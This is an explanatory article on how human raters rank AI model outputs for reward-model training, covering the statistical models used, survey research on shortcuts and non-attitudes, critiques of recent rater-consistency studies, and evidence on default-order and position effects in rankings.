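# Shortcuts and default orders in human rankings of AI outputs

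## How people rank AI outputs and how rankings become training data

Developers of AI models often ask people to read several of a model's outputs for the same request and rank them from best to worst. These people are raters, whether paid or volunteer; many technical papers call them labelers or annotators. Developers use records of what raters preferred, called preference data, to train models to give answers that people like and to measure which of two models people like more.

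A shortcut is a way of ranking outputs that replaces comparing their content with something easier. Some raters leave the list mostly in the order it appeared on screen. Others pick the best and worst outputs and order the rest arbitrarily, or rank by length, formatting or tone. The resulting rankings can look normal even though the rater never compared the outputs.

### From one prompt to a reward model

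InstructGPT is the usual historical example, because OpenAI published the procedure, the instructions to raters and pictures of the rating screen. OpenAI made this family of models by further training GPT-3, its main language model at the time, on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants first took a screening test. For part of it, they ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared those rankings with their own.

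For each prompt, the request that a user types, the developer's models write K different answers, where K ranged from 4 to 9. In one of the published screenshots, the prompt asks for a summary of a news article about parrots. The rater takes the answers one at a time, gives each a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and marks yes or no for a series of possible problems, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. The rater then ranks the answers by moving them from an area headed "To be ranked" into positions that run, in the screenshot, from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

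These raters had therefore worked through each answer separately before they began ranking. The ranking positions also seem to fill only as the rater moves answers into them, so a rater could not submit the displayed order by doing nothing. That would be possible on a screen that opens with a complete list.

OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. If a rater ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, which makes six pairs. A list of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a list of nine gives 36. OpenAI used lists because raters could produce many comparisons quickly in one sitting. But the gain is smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because in a ranking of nine without ties, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training, so a rater's judgement that two answers are equally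 good has no direct effect on the result.

The pairs are used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer to predict what raters would prefer. OpenAI's training set held rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the final stage, the language model answered about 31,000 different prompts over 256,000 training episodes, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm (a method that adjusts a model to increase its reward) then pushed the language model towards higher scores. No rater took part in that stage, so whatever the reward model had learned from the rankings, good or bad, affected the scores of all those answers.

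### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judgment

InstructGPT's raters judged the same answers in two ways. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, which is a pointwise judgment because the rater judges one output at a time. They also ordered five answers, which is a listwise judgment because the rater compares three or more outputs together. In a third kind, pairwise judgment, the rater chooses between two outputs.

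Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that developers commonly train on relative orderings and keep ratings as supplementary information. A pairwise comparison can also record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. But Anthropic reduced the raters' choices to wins and losses before training its reward model. Listwise judgment is more demanding for the rater than pairwise judgment, but it also carries more information, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

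Developers split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did, and also make pairs from pointwise scores by matching the top-scoring answer with one that scored lower. A file of preference pairs may therefore come from raters who looked at two answers, at nine, or at one at a time, and nobody can tell which from the pairs alone.

### Scores from pairs: the Bradley-Terry model

The usual formula for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive number, its strength $p$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

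$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Suppose that three answers A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. A rater then prefers A to B with probability 6/9, or about 67%, and A to C with probability 6/7, or about 86%. Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, $r = \log p$, and call that the score. The formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

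In the example, A scores 1.79 and B scores 1.10. The gap is 0.69, and σ(0.69) is again about 67%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made look as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater prefers A to B, the loss in the example is 0.41. If the rater prefers B, it is 1.10, and the adjustment narrows the gap between the two scores. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this penalty over all the pairs from a prompt:

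$$L = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log \sigma(r_{\text{higher}} - r_{\text{lower}})$$

$L$ is the loss for one prompt, and the sum runs over the pairs from its ranking. In each pair, $r_{\text{higher}}$ is the score of the answer the rater placed higher, and $r_{\text{lower}}$ is the score of the other. The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs. Training minimizes the average of $L$ over all prompts.

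When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the particular examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. Each answer occurs in K−1 pairs, so the model could train on the same text up to eight times, and the pairs within one ranking are strongly correlated. OpenAI therefore treated all the pairs from a prompt as a single element of a training batch, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs per batch. This stopped the overfitting, and the model had to process each answer only once. Lambert adds that averaging within a prompt also keeps prompts with nine answers from outweighing prompts with four.

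### Scores from whole rankings: the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to a complete ranking. It describes the rater as someone who picks the best answer from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end. At each step an answer's chance of being next is its strength divided by the total strength of the answers still in play. For answers ranked from $y_1$ (best) to $y_K$ (worst), this gives

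$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

If A, B and C again have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, A comes first with probability 6/10 and B then beats C with probability 3/4, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.45. The reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 1/10 times 3/9, or about 0.03. With only two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

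Splitting the ranking into pairs does not reproduce this calculation. The three pairwise probabilities in the example multiply to 0.43, not 0.45, because the multiplication treats one ordering as three separate verdicts. Splitting "keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking", according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes the effect for a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. If raters behave as Plackett-Luce describes, splitting the ranking and fitting it whole both converge on the right scores as data accumulate, but fitting it whole gives less variable estimates from the same data. With either method, the paper's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so splitting one ranking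 into 36 pairs does not tighten the bound as 36 rankings would.

Some developers have trained on whole rankings. Lambert gives the example of Starling, an early series of models that used a Plackett-Luce loss.

### What both models assume about the rater

Both models assume that, for a given prompt, the ranking depends only on the quality of the outputs, with one score for each, plus random error. Equivalently, a rater adds a random error to each score and sorts the outputs by the totals. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Plackett-Luce model. Neither model includes an output's position on the screen or how careful the rater was. If raters favour whatever is at the top, the fitting procedure can only treat that habit as quality or as error.

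Under the Plackett-Luce model, two pairs within a ranking are independent if they have no answer in common. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example that shows how strong this assumption is. In theory, a researcher could show a rater five copies of answer A and five copies of answer B and get five independent comparisons from one ranking. The paper rightly describes this as unlikely with a human evaluator, since a person who noticed the copies would decide once between A and B and place all the copies accordingly.

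The size of the error is easier to estimate than its nature. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and raters erred independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picked the better answer roughly 84% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about the same as the rate at which those raters agreed with one another.

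That calculation would no longer hold if raters shared a shortcut, because their errors would not be independent. Two people who both favour the longer answer will often agree. Their agreement shows reliability (repeated judgments give the same result) but not validity (the judgments measure the quality they are supposed to measure).

### Human rankings in 2026

AI models now supply much of the feedback that only people could give when OpenAI built InstructGPT, mainly because they are cheaper. According to Lambert, a single human preference in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Professional workforces still produce human preference data for the most popular language models, and much of the industry regards these data as a competitive advantage, although the exact mix of human and AI feedback in the latest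 models is not public. The default format for collecting preferences is a choice between two outputs, so findings about long lists apply to only part of this work.

Public voting sites are the most visible use of human rankings. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site counts only votes cast before people learn the models' names and turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which the company updated in April 2026. Arena also shares conversation data with the makers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. By 21 August 2026, its text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.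 Scale AI runs a similar public ranking, *SEAL Showdown*.

The margins on such leaderboards are thin. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the last full week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking with 1,527 points, while the tenth-place model had 1,501. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 26-point gap gives the leader about 54% of the votes when the two models are compared directly, so a fairly small habit among voters could change the order.

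Human judgments are also the standard for AI judges, the language models that developers prompt to choose between answers in a rater's place. To find out whether an AI judge predicts what people prefer, a developer has to compare its verdicts with people's own. Lambert cites studies in which AI judges gave inconsistent verdicts and favoured their own answers, and other work in which the best results came from sending the difficult comparisons to humans and most of the rest to AI. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI-made preference data have low noise and high bias. But human data have low bias only if raters err in different directions. If many raters take the same shortcut, the human data are biased too, and a developer who uses them as the standard will mark down an AI judge that doesn't share the bias.

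## Why raters take shortcuts: saving effort and having no preference

A rater may submit a ranking without comparing the answers to save effort, even if they could have told which was best. Another may have no preference and answer only because the screen requires it. A third may make up a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out. More time or pay could help a rater who is saving effort, but not one who has no preference. Researchers developed all three explanations for surveys and choice experiments, decades before anyone ranked the outputs of language models.

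### Saving effort

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon called it satisficing when people settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in giving a careful answer to a question about attitudes: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use these to reach a judgment, and choose a response.

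Krosnick distinguished two ways people shorten this process. In weak satisficing, they go through the steps less thoroughly and may settle for the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment and give something that only looks like an answer, such as the same rating for every item. A rater ranking five AI outputs might skim them all, which is weak satisficing, or submit them in the order they appeared without reading them, which is strong satisficing.

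*Satisficing*, a paper on survey questions, links taking shortcuts to how demanding the question is, people's ability and motivation, and how little the topic matters to them. The last condition is common in AI labelling, where hired raters often judge answers to strangers' questions.

### Having no preference

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, many people had changed sides. If they had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. Converse could fit this pattern with a model in which some people never changed their position and the rest had no position and in effect picked a side at random each time. The model did not allow for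 weak opinions or real changes of mind. Survey researchers call answers from people with no position non-attitudes.

People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Raters may also have to answer because many ranking screens do not accept a blank, even when the rater has no preference, as may happen with two polite replies to "Hello".

### Building a preference on the spot

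The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The construction of preference* (1995) that people often build a preference while answering, rather than retrieving one or guessing. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce different orders. For example, someone may choose A over B yet give B the higher number on a scale.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews cases where people prefer one option when judging options side by side and another when judging each alone. InstructGPT's raters judged answers both ways, so a rater could in principle score one answer higher than another and then rank it lower. Such a preference still carries information, because it reflects something the rater noticed and cared about at the time, but it may change if the screen or wording changes.

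The three explanations overlap in practice. Roberts (2017) notes in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality* that weak attitudes are less coherent, change more easily and are more affected by how a question is asked. A rater with a faint preference also has less reason to make the effort to identify it.

### What each explanation predicts

Applied to rankings, the explanations lead to different expectations:

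| Explanation | The same outputs return | The order on screen changes | The task gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | The ranking repeats if the layout is the same | The ranking moves with the layout | More shortcuts, though more time or pay should reduce them |
| No preference | Agreement is near chance, however long the gap | No steady effect, unless the rater breaks ties by position | More guessing if the rater can no longer tell the outputs apart, and more time or pay helps little |
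| Preference built on the spot | The ranking repeats only if the same features stand out | The ranking may shift in a consistent direction, because the output read first affects how the others look | The ranking depends more on whatever is easiest to notice |

A rater who leaves every list untouched will agree perfectly with their own earlier ranking if the list comes back in the same order. A rater who always picks the top answer because they have no preference looks exactly like one who does so to save effort. Researchers can separate the two by changing the reward for effort. If a rater's rankings stop following the on-screen order when they get higher pay or more time, they could tell the outputs apart all along.

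### The argument that ratings may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, brought these ideas to AI training data. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers who train on ratings assume that raters have preferences about the outputs and that the task captures them.
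2. Sixty years of research shows that people often answer without a preference or build one on the spot, especially on unfamiliar questions and questions of value.
3. A genuine preference should produce the same answer when someone asks the same thing in an equivalent way.
4. In two public datasets, raters often gave different answers to the same or similar items.
5. The less consistent raters also leaned in one direction, so averaging over more people will not cancel the problem.

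They conclude that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one output is clearly better. They also accept that consistency is not enough to prove validity, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent while measuring the wrong thing.

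One framework sorts rater responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information, so developers should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference carries some information, but developers should find a better way to ask. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a confused or inattentive rater, and calls for a better task or better screening. A genuine preference can be used for training even if the rater hasn't fully settled on it. Responses given to save effort have no separate type, but would mostly count as measurement artifacts.

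### Repeated answers in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each person typed an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100, which the person did not see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and at each later turn the person scored two answers from that model.

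Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but they report a share of 56.4% for the median rater.

That second figure is doubtful. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 pairs. Of these, 55% are inconsistent, which is close to the median rater's share. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts, and four answers to a prompt make six pairs, so there are at most 48,066 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The 43,933 pairs may therefore be mostly different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently. If the 56.4% comes from those pairs, it is not evidence of inconsistency. Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 had both the same prompt and the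 same answer.

In 44 of those 65 pairs, the answers also came from the same model, and the researchers classified these pairs one by one. The scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Type | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference. An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1, which they attributed to careless reading.

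The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases only, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, as the researchers acknowledge. It also depends heavily on how they sorted the cases. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks. They classified all 18 greeting and thanks cases as non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 factual cases and none of the other 18. They treat this pattern as support for their four types, but it largely follows from the sorting rule.

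Exact repeats are also an unusual sample, because a model is much more likely to give the same answer twice to "Hello" than to a question about abortion. Greetings, thanks and similar exchanges make up 41% of the 44 cases, but the three largest groups of near-identical greetings that Kirk and colleagues found made up 115 of the 8,011 opening prompts, or 1.4%. Three scores for one greeting also make three pairs, so one rater may account for three of the cases.

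It is also uncertain whether the repeats tested stability over time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but at every turn after the first, raters scored two answers from the same model, which could be identical. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the same data, also describes this design. A rater who sees the same text twice on one screen may mark one copy down just to choose between them.

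Kirk and colleagues had checked a different set, also of 44 cases, in which a rater scored identical answers, usually from closely related models. The median difference between the scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. These answers mostly appeared together, which made it easy to score them consistently, but the result suggests that swings like 10 to 100 are unusual. Kirk's team recommends counting two answers as tied unless their scores differ by more than a threshold of 5 to 10 points, partly because raters can't reproduce an exact position on a slider without numbers.

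### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has no AI outputs. It contains 100 people's scores for 150 user prompts, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (36%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. For the median rater, the share was 36.7%.

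The researchers thought that the prompts in four of the seven pairs deserved different scores. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its pair asks what personal details the school keeps. In their detailed analysis, the researchers count raters as consistent if they scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. By that rule, raters made the distinction the researchers expected in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs.

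The three pairs with equivalent prompts are better evidence, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Of 281 pairs of scores, 71% were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The results for each pair fit different explanations. For the reactor prompts, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65 with the new wording. A shift in one direction suggests that the wording affected judgments, as it would if raters were forming them on the spot. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out, which looks more like guessing or inattention. For two harmless questions about executives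 at Goldman Sachs, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

### Does filtering out inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. Raters with less variation than the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between variation and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers report that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts.

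However, this measure compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same one. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often give different scores within a theme. A rater who scores almost everything about self-harm as dangerous will look consistent and strict, while one who separates mild requests from serious ones will look inconsistent and lenient. The measure itself may therefore produce part of the correlation.

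The 18.6% also appears too high. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The published figure seems to be the sum of these two percentages. If so, filtering out the less consistent half would change about 11% of verdicts. Flips are also more likely than usual in this dataset, because Li's team chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a few votes can decide the majority. As the researchers say, it is an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

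These results don't show how often a rater would reverse a ranking. A rater who scores every answer 20 points lower on a second day still ranks them in the same order. The researchers define a test of presentation order, in which a rater sees the same two answers again with their positions swapped, but they did not run it, so their experiments provide no evidence about default orders.

### Could it just be inattention?

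A simpler explanation is that raters sometimes stopped paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject matter, and persist among people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently. They present no separate analysis to support this reply.

For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded the 8 of 108 raters who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7. But three checks reliably catch only raters who are often inattentive. A rater whose attention lapses at random on 10% of items still has a 73% chance of passing all three, and would be inattentive for at least one of the two scores in 19% of pairs.

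The differences between prompts are stronger evidence against purely random lapses, which should affect the Goldman Sachs questions about as often as the reactor prompts. But raters who skimmed to save effort could produce the same differences. A quick look is enough to see that a question about an executive's degree is harmless, but not enough to see that two technical requests amount to the same thing.

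### Working conditions that encourage shortcuts

Pay per task rewards speed. A rater who gets $1 per ranking earns $12 an hour at five minutes per ranking and $30 an hour at two. A tight time limit can have a similar effect, because even a conscientious rater may have to skim or guess to finish. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to allow realistic amounts of time, review unusually fast work and avoid pay schemes that penalize careful thought. This is practical advice; their experiments did not vary pay or time.

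Long answers take more effort to rank properly. Nine answers of 300 words each would take about 11 minutes to read once at 240 words a minute, before any comparison. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue, so PRISM's raters had much less to read. When answers are technical, a rater who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to form a preference, however much time and money they are given. The large swings on the reactor and software prompts are consistent with this, but with only three equivalent pairs, the effect of technical content is hard to separate from other differences between the prompts.

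Careful comparison takes the most work when answers are nearly equal, which is also when it makes the least difference to quality. The rater may also have no preference. A scale with no midpoint, like the one Anthropic used in its early work, makes such a rater record one anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option for these cases, which would let an indifferent rater answer honestly. But it would also let a tired rater skip the comparison, and Krosnick counted "don't know" among the answers that people give to save effort.

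## Leaving the list as it was shown: default orders and position effects

The quickest way to rank a list is to submit it in the order shown. Most of what researchers know about this shortcut comes from surveys and elections, where people rank candidates or other items. A few experiments have tested whether order affects how people compare AI outputs, but nearly all used pairs rather than lists.

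### One list, three terms

Suppose a screen shows four answers in the order A, B, C, D. This is the default order, the one in place before the rater does anything. A rater who compared the answers carefully would rank them B, D, A, C, from best to worst.

Pattern ranking means submitting a ranking that follows the layout, regardless of what the outputs contain. A rater who goes from top to bottom submits A, B, C, D. If the developer shuffles the list to C, A, D, B, the same rater submits C, A, D, B, and answer C moves from third place to first although its text is unchanged. Election researchers call top-to-bottom ranking donkey voting. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) treats it as one of several patterns that voters can make on a grid of ovals, along with zigzags and lines with a single bend.

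A position effect is a change in an output's rank caused by where it appeared on the screen, and it can occur even when the rater has read everything. Suppose the careful rater gives a little extra credit to whichever output comes first. The ranking stays B, D, A, C when B is shown first, but becomes B, A, D, C when A is shown first, because the extra credit moves A ahead of D.

Averages can hide whether a few raters copy the displayed order or many raters slightly favor the top answer. Suppose 10% of raters always rank answers from top to bottom as shown, and position doesn't affect the rest. The 10% rank an answer first when it is at the top and third on average when it is anywhere else, so being at the top improves its average rank across all raters by 0.2. The same shift would appear if every rater read carefully but moved the top answer up one place in one list out of five. If another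 10% always ranked from bottom to top, the averages would show no position effect, even though a fifth of the rankings were made without regard to content.

### What "unchanged" means on different screens

How much work the default order saves depends on the screen. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, describe what a top-to-bottom ranking looks like in the common formats:

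| Format | What the rater does | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | Leaves the list as it is | None, if the screen accepts a list that nobody has moved |
| Grid of buttons, with a row for each answer and a column for each rank | Clicks along the diagonal from top left to bottom right | One click per answer |
| Typed numbers | Types 1, 2, 3, 4 down the page | One number per answer |
| Menus | Selects 1, 2, 3, 4 down the page, or leaves the items in a sortable box where they are | One selection per answer, or none |

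When raters use a grid or type numbers, ranking answers in the order shown takes as many actions as any other ranking, so it saves only reading and thinking. With drag and drop, it can also save the work of moving answers. The ranking positions on InstructGPT's screen started empty, but raters could still fill them by taking the answers from top to bottom.

A ranking that matches the default order doesn't prove that the rater took a shortcut, because a careful rater will sometimes choose the same order. If the software shuffles the answers, a careful rater's ranking will match the default order on average once in 24 times with four answers and half the time with two.

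### Breaking a tie or changing a preference

A rater who sees no difference between two answers may pick the upper one because they have to choose. Another rater would normally prefer the lower answer but picks the upper one because it came first. The better answer loses only in the second case. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) separates the two cases by classifying preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent. A robust preference stays the same when the order changes, a fragile one can reverse, and an indifferent rater has no preference between the answers.

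A rater who sees a pair in both orders and picks the upper answer each time could be indifferent or could have a weak preference. Showing both orders can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher needs another test, such as planting an error in one answer or letting the rater declare a tie.

Yin and colleagues tested AI models, not people. When the models compared résumés or colours, order did more than break ties, because it sometimes led them to choose a strictly worse option. *Utility Engineering* (2025), also about AI models, averaged each model's choices over both orders, so that always choosing the first option counted as an even split. This helped the researchers predict the model's other choices, and they concluded that models use order to express indifference when they have to choose.

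In an extreme case of indifference, Atsusaka and Kim asked survey respondents to rank blank lines by importance, as practice, and told them to answer however they liked. Of the 540 people who saw three lines, 67.8% ranked them from top to bottom, as did 57.9% of the 542 who saw four. If they had ranked at random, the shares would have been 16.7% and 4.2%. Many people therefore follow the displayed order when they have nothing else to go on. But about 42% of those with four lines did something else, including 5% who went from bottom to top, so counting top-to-bottom rankings misses many people who have no preference.

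### The uniformity test

The uniformity test looks for signs that raters followed the layout. The researcher shuffles the list separately for each rater, then writes down the ranks the rater gave from the top of the screen to the bottom, regardless of which answers appeared there. This sequence is the rater's recorded pattern. A rater who ranks the answers from top to bottom always produces 1-2-3-4. The careful rater in the example, who prefers B, D, A, C, produces 3-1-4-2 when the screen shows A, B, C, D, and 4-3-2-1 when it shows C, A, D, B.

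Four answers can appear in 24 orders, and the careful rater produces a different pattern for each one. If the software uses all 24 orders equally often, each pattern has a probability of 1/24, or 4.2%. This holds for a rater with any fixed preference, so it also holds for a group of raters whose preferences differ. A pattern that appears much more than 4.2% of the time is therefore evidence that some raters followed the layout.

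Atsusaka measures the overall departure from even shares with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{J!} \frac{(N\hat{p}_r - N/J!)^2}{N/J!}$$

$J$ is the number of items, $N$ is the number of rankings, and $\hat{p}_r$ is the share of rankings with pattern $r$. For each of the $J!$ possible patterns, the formula compares the number of rankings observed with the number expected. The larger the total, the less likely it is that chance alone would produce such uneven results.

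The test can miss careless raters, because someone who clicks at random produces every pattern equally often, just as careful raters do. It can also give a positive result when nobody is careless, because the calculation assumes that careful rankings don't depend on the order shown. If careful raters favor the answer shown at the top, 1-2-3-4 becomes more common, and the test doesn't distinguish this from pattern ranking. It also doesn't identify which individuals ranked by pattern.

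Atsusaka notes that the test becomes difficult with more than five or six items, because the number of possible patterns grows so fast. InstructGPT's longest lists have nine answers and so 362,880 possible patterns, about 11 times the number of prompts in its training set. The researcher also needs a record of the order in which each rater saw the answers, which a file of preference pairs may not include.

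### How often survey respondents follow the layout

Atsusaka and Kim applied the test to 1,082 US adults who ranked their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. They used a grid of buttons, and the software shuffled the items. 8.8% of respondents ranked the items in the order shown and 6.7% in the reverse order, while the expected share for each was 4.2%. Patterns this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

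Some careful respondents would have ranked the items straight down or up the list anyway. If all the other rankings were spread evenly over the 24 patterns, about 5% of respondents went down the list because of the layout and about 3% went up it. An anchor question, a ranking with a known right answer, gave a much higher estimate of 31.6% for the share of rankings that ignored content. The difference may arise because the first two estimates leave out less regular patterns and random clicking.

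About half of the respondents answered the identity question again later in the survey. Top-to-bottom rankings were about twice as common among people who changed their ranking (17.5%) as among those who repeated it (8.9%). One would expect this if the layout had determined some of the rankings that changed.

Atsusaka looked for position effects as well as patterns in an online survey before the November 2022 elections. In Oakland, California, 258 people ranked ten candidates for mayor. In Alaska, 354 people ranked four candidates for the US House of Representatives and four for the US Senate. The software shuffled the candidates for each respondent. Atsusaka estimated how each position affected each candidate's average rank and chance of being ranked.

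Of these 264 effects, 24 (9%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, and the 24 showed almost no consistent pattern. Atsusaka concludes that respondents were hardly susceptible to particular positions, but the survey was too small to rule out moderate effects. Oakland supplied 200 of the 264 estimates, and only about 26 people there saw any given candidate in any given position. By a rough calculation, a position had to change a candidate's average rank by more than one place out of ten for the effect to be significant.

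The evidence of pattern ranking was much stronger. Respondents ranked the same candidates twice, once when a complete ranking was required and once when it was optional, and the software shuffled the list each time. Atsusaka found that 31% of respondents gave the same pattern of ranks both times for the House candidates, and 37% did for the Senate candidates. A careful respondent with a settled preference could do this only if the candidates appeared in the same order twice, which happened to 3% of respondents for the House and 1.6% for the Senate. Roughly three in ten people therefore seem to have followed the layout in both questions, although a few matches may come from guessing. The analysis leaves out people who ranked only one or two candidates when a complete ranking was optional.

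### Why the rate is lower on real ballots

Alaska's election officials list candidates alphabetically in the first of 40 districts and move the top name to the bottom in each following district. Atsusaka used this rotation to estimate donkey voting in the 2022 Senate race. In every fourth district, for example, the ballot listed Murkowski, Tshibaka, Chesbro and Kelley. If voters who prefer that ranking are spread evenly over the state, any extra share it gets in those districts comes from people who ranked the candidates in the order listed.

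The extra share was 3.2 percentage points for that order and 1.4, 0.6 and 0.6 points for the other three. Atsusaka summarizes this as 0.6% to 3% of ballots, counting only voters who ranked all four candidates.

Of the four estimates, the highest two are for the orders that began with the leading candidates, Lisa Murkowski and Kelly Tshibaka. If every donkey voter had ignored the names completely, all four should be about equal. Some voters may have chosen the top name on purpose and then followed the printed order for the rest. Differences between districts could also explain part of the spread.

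Comparing 31% or 37% with 3% exaggerates the gap between surveys and elections, because the survey figures include any pattern that a respondent repeated, while the ballot figures include only top-to-bottom rankings. The rate of top-to-bottom rankings in the identity survey seems to be about 5%, much closer to the rate on the ballots.

Real differences probably remain between voters and survey respondents. Voters chose to take part in an election whose result affected them, while respondents had little at stake. Voters with no opinion of the weaker candidates could also leave them blank, which removed their ballots from the estimate.

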